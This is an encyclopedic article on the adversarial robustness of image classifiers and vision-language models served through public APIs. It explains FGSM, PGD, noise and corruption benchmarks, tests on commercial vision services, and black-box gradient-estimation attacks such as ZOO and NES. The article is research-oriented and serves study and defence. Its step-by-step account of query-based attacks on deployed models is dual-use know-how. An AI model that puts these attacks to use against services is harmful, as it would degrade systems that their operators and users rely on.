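# Adversarial robustness of machine learning models behind public APIs

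## What robustness means and what an API reveals

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly changes its inputs to cause an error. The problem is older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting past linear spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages. It became a large research field after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a person could hardly see in a photograph could make image classifiers name the wrong object. In one illustration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labels every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

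Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) on their own servers. Customers send an image, text or recording through an application programming interface (API) and receive an answer. Each exchange is called a query. Someone who sees only the answers has black-box access, while someone who knows the parameters has white-box access. Most of the basic mathematics of robustness assumes white-box access, so the threat to a model behind an API depends on how much of that mathematics an outsider can carry out using only the answers.

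### A classifier and its decision boundary

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The model uses these to compute a score for each category, and usually converts the scores into confidences that add up to one. Given a photograph of a panda, a classifier with 1,000 categories might give "panda" a confidence of 0.90 and "gibbon" 0.06, with the other 998 categories sharing the remaining 0.04. The model's answer is the category with the highest score.

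If someone alters the picture bit by bit so that the panda score falls and the gibbon score rises, the two scores eventually tie, and just beyond the tie the answer flips. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. Each photograph is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the robustness of the answer "panda" depends on how close that point is to the nearest part of the boundary.

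The difference between the original input and the changed one is the perturbation, written δ. If the changed picture still shows a panda but the model no longer labels it "panda", the picture is an adversarial example. The two pictures can seem identical to the human eye (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026). An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "gibbon".

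### Norms, budgets and the robust risk

"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, a function that turns a list of numbers into a single length, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out the three in common use:

- l∞, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the list.
- l2, written ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- l0, written ‖δ‖₀, counts how many numbers changed at all, by whatever amount.

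The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation that a test allows, measured in a stated norm. A common choice for images is l∞ with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value change by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when every value changes by less than that.

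A perturbation budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated, because the norms rank changes differently. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l∞ length of 0.031, an l2 length of about 12.2 and an l0 length of 150,528. Turning one black pixel white gives lengths of 1, about 1.7 and 3.

With the budget fixed, the model f is robust at an input x with right answer y if

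f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness is hard to measure because it concerns every permitted version of an input. At 8/255, a colour value away from the ends of the range has 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph has about 185,000 digits, far too many to test. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model answers correctly, takes one query per input to measure. Robust accuracy, the share still answered correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget, depends on how well the attack searches.

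Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the condition into a quantity that one can optimise. Let θ stand for the parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training aims at a low average loss. The robust risk replaces the loss at each input by the worst loss within the budget:

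ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over inputs and their correct answers. The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, and a defender who trains for robustness chooses θ to minimize the whole expression. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the robust risk is the share of inputs for which the condition above fails. Szegedy's group had instead fixed a wrong answer l and looked for the smallest δ, measured in the l2 norm, for which f(x + δ) = l and every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

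### Where norms and eyes disagree

A small ε is meant to ensure that the changed picture looks the same to a person and so keeps its right answer. Norms measure this similarity poorly, because a visible change can produce a small distance and a barely visible one can produce a large distance. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible yet can produce a large distance. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that small rotations and translations alone can significantly degrade accuracy, so a model could pass every test within the ε limit and still fail when the camera is tilted.

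Conversely, two images can be close together and still show different things. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a handwritten 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in l2. Shifting each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25 leaves it easy to read, yet moves it an l2 distance of 7, more than twice as far. The l∞ norm does better on this example but has the same weakness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) shows perturbations of equal l∞ size, some of which keep the true label while others change it. A budget large enough to include the harmless ones also includes the others, and a model that never changed its answer within that budget would be wrong whenever the true label changed. Perfect robust accuracy under such a budget may be neither achievable nor desirable.

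How visible perturbations are at the usual budgets depends on the images and the attack. At 4/255, volunteers looking at faces in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did no better than chance. At 8/255, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found the change comparable, on one perceptual measure, to cropping two pixels and resizing, though it was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew they were looking for alterations spotted 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In the same paper, people were asked to pick the 20 most altered of 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They picked 84% of one attack's images but only about 30% of those from two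 others. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts chose 16/255 as imperceptible by majority vote.

So ε is a convention that many researchers have adopted without much argument. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms, half of them because other papers did. Its tests on people gave equal reason for caution about structural similarity and distances computed by a deep network, so neither was a ready replacement. Researchers still use norms because they are easy to compute and laboratories that use the same one can compare results.

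A request for forbidden content changes what the user is asking, so it is not a small perturbation. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, describes that field's problems as less clearly defined.

### Why small changes can work

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the simplest explanation, and it needs no neural network. Take a linear score, s(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ, with one weight wᵢ for each input value. A perturbation adds Σwᵢδᵢ to the score. Under an l∞ budget each term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, and it does so when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), that is, when each value moves the full distance in the direction of its own weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

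ε · Σ|wᵢ|,

or εmn for n inputs with weights of average size m. The budget per pixel stays the same as the picture grows, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

With 150,528 inputs, illustrative weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one input by ε moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003. Changing all of them can move it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 47. In a two-class logistic model, a score of 5 already means a confidence above 99%, so a shift of 47 is enough to reverse almost any classification. The shift is this large because all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so it mostly cancels.

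For a deep network there is no single list of weights, but there is a gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as if it were linear near x and put the gradient where the weights had been. The result is the fast gradient sign method. First compute the loss for the original image and its right answer. Then compute the gradient with respect to the image, which the ordinary machinery of training provides. Discard everything in it except the signs, multiply by ε, and add:

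x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For a targeted attack one subtracts instead, using the loss for the class that the attacker wants.

A single step of this kind can make a model misclassify most of its inputs. In logistic regression, where the method is exact, the error rate for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A maxout network, a deep model of the period, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the published example for GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as support for their view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

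The linear explanation of adversarial examples has not held up in its strict form, which assumes that a network behaves as one linear function around an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many pieces between an image and its adversarial version, with more in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. Small changes to the input can still add up across many pieces if the slopes roughly agree from one piece to the next. The linear argument is best taken as proof that high dimension alone is sufficient for the effect, and as a heuristic for deep networks.

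It also doesn't explain why a trained model would put weight on thousands of details that no person would use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these details are informative. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, E[y·g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation δ, E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Some features are useful but not robustly useful. Training for accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so the model learns both, and an attacker can perturb an image to make the fragile features point to the wrong label.

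They took training images, perturbed each one so that a standard model assigned it to some other class t, and relabelled it as t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called trucks. They then trained a fresh model on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, normal training gives 95.3% accuracy. Training on the "mislabelled" set gave 63.3% when t was random, and 43.7% when t followed from the original class by a fixed rule, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what a robust model uses, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust model.

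This account also explains transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. Two models trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Keeping a model's parameters secret behind an API therefore doesn't hide these features, because an attacker can find similar ones by training another model on similar data.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause. They cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not exploit such features and from which a new model learns nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a later reply, objects to the theory in its title and describes it as looking for the cause purely in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for a cause inside the model. They propose that networks store more features than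 they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The stored features then overlap, so an attacker can change one of them a lot by changing many of them a little. In toy models with 100 features in 20 hidden units, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure.

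The accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a model drop its fragile features, which leaves it fewer features to pack in. On synthetic data with known features, the model dropped exactly the fragile ones. The sum over small weights describes how fragile features add up, regardless of how they arose. Still, Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that no explanation was widely accepted, and nothing since has clearly settled the question.

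### Projected gradient descent

Since the slope changes along the way, one large step is a crude search. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones and looks at the slope again each time. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard way to attack the inner maximum of the robust risk. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

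Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest permitted one. Under an l∞ budget, the projection simply clips each colour value to its permitted range. If a value began at 120 and may reach 128, and a step takes it to 129, the projection sets it back to 128. Values must also stay within the range of a valid image. The method is called "descent" because it decreases the negated loss, which means it increases the loss itself.

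PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the case for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, all of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no method that uses only gradients will do much better. They concede that an isolated higher peak could still exist, so surviving PGD is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

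Both methods need ∇ₓL, and computing it exactly takes the parameters. An API does not hand those out.

### What happens to a request, and what comes back

A picture sent to an API passes through several stages before anyone sees an answer. The service decodes the file into pixel values, resizes the picture to the dimensions that the model expects, runs the model, compares the scores with thresholds, and formats a reply. The outsider can test only the whole chain:

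answer = threshold(model(resize(decode(file)))).

Each stage can alter a perturbation. Rounding to whole pixel values removes changes smaller than half a step. Resizing a large photograph blends many of the sender's pixels into one, so a budget measured on the file differs from the budget at the model's input. Compression can have a larger effect. *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that read a screenshot and return the place to click, caused errors in 75.07% of attempts on the model OS-Atlas. Applying JPEG compression or a mild blur before the model reduced that rate to below 21%, and attempts to force one particular wrong click succeeded less than 5% of the time. The attack had not taken these operations into account, and an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, might do much better. Compression also lowered OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by about five points.

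Changing the threshold moves the decision boundary without changing the model. A moderation service that blocks images scoring above 0.7 will block an image that scores 0.75, but will allow it if the threshold is raised to 0.8.

What the outsider learns depends on the form of the reply. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, distinguishes replies that give all scores, only the top few scores, or only a label. Free text is a fourth kind.

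With full scores the outsider knows the margin, the gap between the right class and its nearest rival, and can watch it respond. Send x, then send x with a small step h in some direction v, and the change in a score s divided by h approximates the slope in that direction:

( s(x + hv) − s(x) ) / h ≈ v · ∇ₓs(x).

In principle, then, an attacker who sees full scores can recover the gradient that keeping the model secret was meant to hide. Measuring it one input value at a time takes 150,529 queries for an image with 150,528 values.

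Top-k replies give scores for only the k highest-scoring classes. Services have practical reasons to limit replies this way. Google's image-labelling API, for example, draws on tens of thousands of labels, and few customers want a score for each. It usually returned about ten labels per image when *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested it. If a class is not on the list, an attacker knows only that it scored no higher than the last one shown. This hardly hinders an untargeted attack, which can use the fall in the top score as a guide, but a targeted attack has no score to follow until its chosen class enters the list.

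When an API returns only a label, an outsider can't see how the model's confidence changes as the picture changes. Every query returns "panda" as long as the picture stays on the same side of the decision boundary, whether the confidence is 0.99 or 0.51. The outsider learns which side of the boundary the picture is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured roughly how many more queries an attack needs when an API reveals less. They ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with an l∞ budget of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all class probabilities available, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. Success rates fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% and 90%. Each setting used a different algorithm,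 so the ratios partly reflect how efficient the 2018 methods were, and the label-only figures come from 100 images rather than 1,000. The results still suggest that withholding scores increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

Free text is harder to place on this scale. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a model that takes images and text together, in which an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists, and a decoder writes the reply. The outsider receives many words and usually no score. A service that samples its words may describe the same picture differently each time, so one changed reply proves little. There is also no fixed list of classes to define an error, so somebody has to decide whether calling the panda "a black-and-white bear" is a mistake.

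## Random noise and ordinary image damage

Images sent to an API may be grainy, blurred or badly compressed without anyone having tried to cause an error, and models make mistakes on these images too. Geometry connects these accidental mistakes to adversarial examples and explains how a model can label 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph correctly even though an image it mislabels lies more than a hundred times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy does.

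### Average case and worst case

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation that an attack can find within the budget. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average instead. Let C be a collection of kinds of damage, such as fog or motion blur, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. The corruption robustness of a model f is

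E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

which is the chance that f labels a randomly damaged picture correctly. Nobody picks the damage with the model in mind. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, applies the same idea to random perturbations and calls the result probabilistic robustness. An outsider can estimate it even when an API returns only labels, by sending noisy copies and counting the errors. Counting errors on random copies doesn't reveal the worst case.

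The linear score of the previous section shows how far apart the two can be. There, moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 in chosen directions shifted the score by about 47. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the average shift is zero and the typical shift, with the same weights of 0.01, is

0.01 × 0.0314 × √150,528 ≈ 0.12.

The chosen perturbation moves the score 388 times as far (√150,528 ≈ 388), although the two have the same length in every norm.

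### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that the decision boundary near an image x is flat and that its nearest point is at an l2 distance r. Add Gaussian noise, an independent random number with standard deviation σ for each colour value. Movement parallel to the boundary brings the image no closer to it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so that part is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The model errs when it exceeds r, which happens with probability

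P(error) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(error rate).

An error rate of 1% therefore puts the boundary 2.33σ from the original image. The noise has a length of about σ√n, or 388σ for this image size, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Reducing the error rate to one in a million copies moves the boundary only to 4.75σ, about twice as far away.

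### Do adversarial examples follow from errors in noise?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this geometry largely accounts for adversarial examples in real networks. If so, we can explain them without assuming a strangely shaped decision boundary.

The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which real networks don't have, so researchers tested how well it predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level σ at which the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD). Most of the measured distances were close to the predictions. The largest departure was in a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, whose errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest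 error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

In one of their examples, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image only 0.024 away that the model labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, the model would err on about 38% of noisy copies, so the formula probably fails here because that boundary is not flat at the scale of the noise.

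Part of the argument holds whatever the shape of the set of errors. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate μ in the noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible at a given error rate. In the five models that Ford and colleagues checked, the distances were already close to this maximum, so pushing errors further from noisy images would require fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the claim about the clean photograph rests on the experiment.

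The link between noise and nearby errors has exceptions. A network trained against attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gained robustness to small perturbations without getting any better at handling noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) goes further and concludes that the two are independent. It covers a wider range of damage, including rotations and losses of contrast. In line with this, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast, against 85.7% for the ordinary model. The link is well supported for Gaussian noise in the networks Ford and colleagues tested, but it doesn't extend to image damage in general.

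The link also provides an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none improved robustness to Gaussian noise. Passing such a check is only weak evidence that a defence works, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, which attackers had also bypassed, made a model's answers 41% less likely to flip under small everyday perturbations.

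### Noise against Google's Cloud Vision API

The best-known test of random noise on a commercial service is reported in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017). The researchers used the service's demonstration website on 7 April 2017, with no knowledge of the model or its full list of labels. They added impulse noise, which turns each colour value fully dark or fully bright with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They raised p in steps of five percentage points until none of the returned labels were related to the original picture.

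"Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise" (2017) reports that the API mislabeled photographs after impulse noise set a random share of their pixels to extreme values. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the average share needed to change the API's labels was 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every photograph. A teapot was labeled "Biology" and an airplane "Bird". On 40 photographs of faces, the API stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8%. Gaussian noise gave similar results.

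People could still recognise the pictures, but they could plainly see the noise. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, impulse noise at 14.25% has an l2 length of at least 73, about six times that of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The experiment therefore shows how the 2017 service handled badly damaged images, but provides little evidence of how it handled small perturbations.

Hosseini and colleagues then passed the noisy pictures through a smoothing filter before submitting them, and mostly got the original labels back. In one example, noise had replaced all eight labels of a gazelle photograph with four others, such as "Ecosystem" and "Leaf". Filtering restored all eight with almost the same confidence scores. However, the experimenters knew which kind of noise they had added, so they could use a filter that suited it.

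Two papers from 2019 give mixed reports on whether services had improved. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* reports attack success rates of about 100% for Gaussian and impulse noise, at suitable strengths, against Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Amazon's service labelled more than half of the altered images correctly, perhaps because it cleaned them first. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* describes Google's service as more robust to perturbations than a few years before, though it still mislabelled rotated photographs. These results cannot be assumed to hold for the models the companies run now.

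### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Each of these tests used its own pictures and noise, so their results are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a common benchmark. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The kinds are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital.

Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet. For a corruption c,

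CE(c) = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, one can multiply back to recover the actual error rates:

| Damage | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
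| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 46.7% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32.2% |

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its error relative to AlexNet's, not the share of damaged pictures it gets wrong. Multiplying its score for each of the 15 kinds of damage by AlexNet's error on that kind gives an average error of about 61%, compared with 23.9% on clean images. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to about 79%. Damage therefore adds about 37 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and about 35 to AlexNet's. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on damaged pictures because it makes fewer mistakes overall, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two.

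Later models did much better. DINOv2, a 2023 model that used extra training data, has the lowest mCE on the public leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, at 28.2%.

When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from every benchmark image before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also erased fine detail in images that weren't noisy. A service that doesn't know what damage to expect therefore can't count on the recovery that Hosseini's group saw.

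Compression can affect accuracy as much as the damage under study. ImageNet-C comes as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested a model that labelled 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files. People can hardly tell the two versions apart. A model behind an API that recompresses uploads could therefore score quite differently from the same model in a laboratory.

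### More data and larger models

Companies train their vision models on ever larger collections of images, so robustness might improve without anyone working on it. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six types of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
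- semi-transparent circles and similar shapes laid over the picture
- a second, more varied family of geometric overlays
- objects cut out and placed on a new background
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

None of these had a limit in any norm, and none used a model's gradients. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the results are closer to average-case robustness. The attack success rate was the share of images that a model first labelled correctly and then got wrong after the change. Averaged over the six types, the fitted trend was

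success rate (in %) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images),

so ten times as much data went with a fall of about 3.2 points. But larger training sets tend to go with larger models (the correlation was 0.59). With both in one formula, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only 0.46 points and a tenfold increase in parameters for 12.5. From the smallest training set to the largest, the first formula predicts an improvement of about 13 points and the second about 2.

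Data quality may matter more than quantity. The most robust model, the largest DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images were close to it but less robust. Zimmerli and colleagues can't isolate the cause because the 36 existing models they compared differ in many ways, and they name poor documentation of the training sets as a limitation. They also leave open whether the trends would hold for attacks that use gradients.

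### Commercial models that read images

Recent commercial services often use vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and reply in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) calls such models "fairly robust to many common corruptions", presumably because their training data contain many damaged images. They are less robust in tests that depend on fine detail.

*Losing the Plot* (2025) tested three commercial models on questions about damaged charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on clean charts, 88%, and performed well under JPEG compression. Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 45% under severe motion blur and 51% under severe defocus blur. GPT-4o was moderately robust but often gave confident wrong answers. The models still answered questions about charts that people could hardly read, so a customer would have had no warning that the image was too poor.

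*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise typographic properties such as font and colour. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between capability and robustness, but three models are few for such a claim, and Gemini would still score about 49% under blur, level with Qwen. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a broader benchmark, covering 14 kinds of damage, in which robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy. GPT-5.2 even improved under mild JPEG compression, from 53.5% to 61.8%.

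Blur is a recurring weakness. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), glass blur was the most harmful kind of image damage at low severity for Gemma3-12B and three sizes of InternVL3.5, all models with public parameters. At high severity, zoom blur was the most harmful or tied for most harmful. Robustness to noise alone would be a poor guide to how any of these models handles a photograph blurred by camera shake.

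### What training on noise can and cannot do

Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to the training pictures while keeping their labels. It works best on the kind of damage it imitates. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, and its average accuracy across the kinds of damage they could test rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. But its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with changed contrast.

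Models trained on noisy images still make many errors on new images with the same noise. One CIFAR-10 model reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Training with weaker noise may not help at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly retrained ResNet-50 to give the same answer with and without mild uniform noise, and its mCE got worse at every strength they tried.

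Noise augmentation also moves the decision boundary away, so it gives some protection against very small chosen perturbations, as Ford's group found. The formula shows why the protection runs out. Suppose that training has brought the error rate down to 1% at σ = 0.4, which is heavy noise when black is 0 and white is 1. A flat boundary then lies at an l2 distance of 0.93. If all the weights have about the same size, an attacker can cover that distance by moving each of the 150,528 values by

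0.93 / 388 ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.6 of one step in an 8-bit image. The usual budget of 8/255 is 13 times larger. To push the boundary beyond that budget, the model would need an error rate of 1% at σ ≈ 5.2, where nothing of the picture would be left.

A model can reduce its exposure to l∞ attacks, which combine small changes across many input values, by relying on fewer of those values. Training with Gaussian noise does not favor such a model, because the noise's effect on a linear score depends only on the l2 length of the weights. Consistent with this, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with random perturbations improved robustness to random perturbations but left worst-case robustness near zero. Noise can help more when the service also adds it at prediction time and averages the answers, a method that some proofs of robustness rely on.

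*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a goal between average-case and worst-case robustness: the model should answer correctly on all but a small share of the perturbations around an input. This is a sensible goal for a service whose main problem is poor cameras. But an attacker who searches for errors may still find one close to the input, even if that share is very small.

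## Attacks that use the returned scores

If an API returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate gradients by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. With enough of these estimates, the attacker can run projected gradient descent (PGD) almost as if the model's parameters were public. The main obstacle is the number of queries this takes.

### One colour value at a time

The direct approach is to measure the slope for every colour value separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the formula

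∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ) ) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function from its values alone. Stepping to both sides of x costs a second query, but the effect of curvature cancels, so the error shrinks with h² instead of h. Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier they attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. These have 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

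For an untargeted attack, f is the difference between the logarithm of the correct class's confidence and the logarithm of the highest confidence among the other classes. The logarithm matters because trained networks often assign nearly all the confidence to one class. If another class's confidence doubles from 0.0006% to 0.0012%, the raw score barely changes, but its logarithm rises by 0.69.

ZOO measures the gradient for only a small batch of values at a time, adjusts those values, and then picks another batch. On ImageNet, it also reduces the number of values to 3,072 by searching over a 32-by-32-pixel image, which it enlarges and adds to the photograph.

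On 150 photographs, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time, using up to 384,000 queries per photograph. ZOO minimises the l2 distance along with f but does not cap the size of the perturbation, so its success rate is meaningful only alongside that size. Its perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a strong white-box attack that succeeded every time. Chen's group also tried one deliberately hard targeted attack, which aimed to have a photograph of a bagel classified as a "grand piano". It succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, with "grand piano" as the top class at a confidence of just over 0.6%.

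The researchers ran the model on their own computer, so they could change a pixel value by an h of only 0.0001. An ordinary 8-bit image file sent to an API could not store that change, because it is about a fortieth of the smallest difference between two pixel values.

### Random directions in pairs

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. In their 2018 paper on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues used it to estimate the gradient for PGD. Let F be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the log confidence of the target class. NES replaces F by its average over a small cloud of noisy copies of the picture,

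F_σ(x) = E[ F(x + σu) ],

where u is a list of independent standard normal numbers. A noisy copy θ = x + σu has a probability density π(θ | x) proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖₂² / 2σ²). Moving x changes how likely each copy is but doesn't change the model's score for that copy. The derivative therefore falls on the density, which the attacker knows:

∇F_σ(x) = E[ F(θ) · ∇ₓ log π(θ | x) ] = E[ F(x + σu) · u ] / σ.

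The last step uses ∇ₓ log π = (θ − x)/σ² = u/σ. The result contains only returned scores and numbers that the attacker drew.

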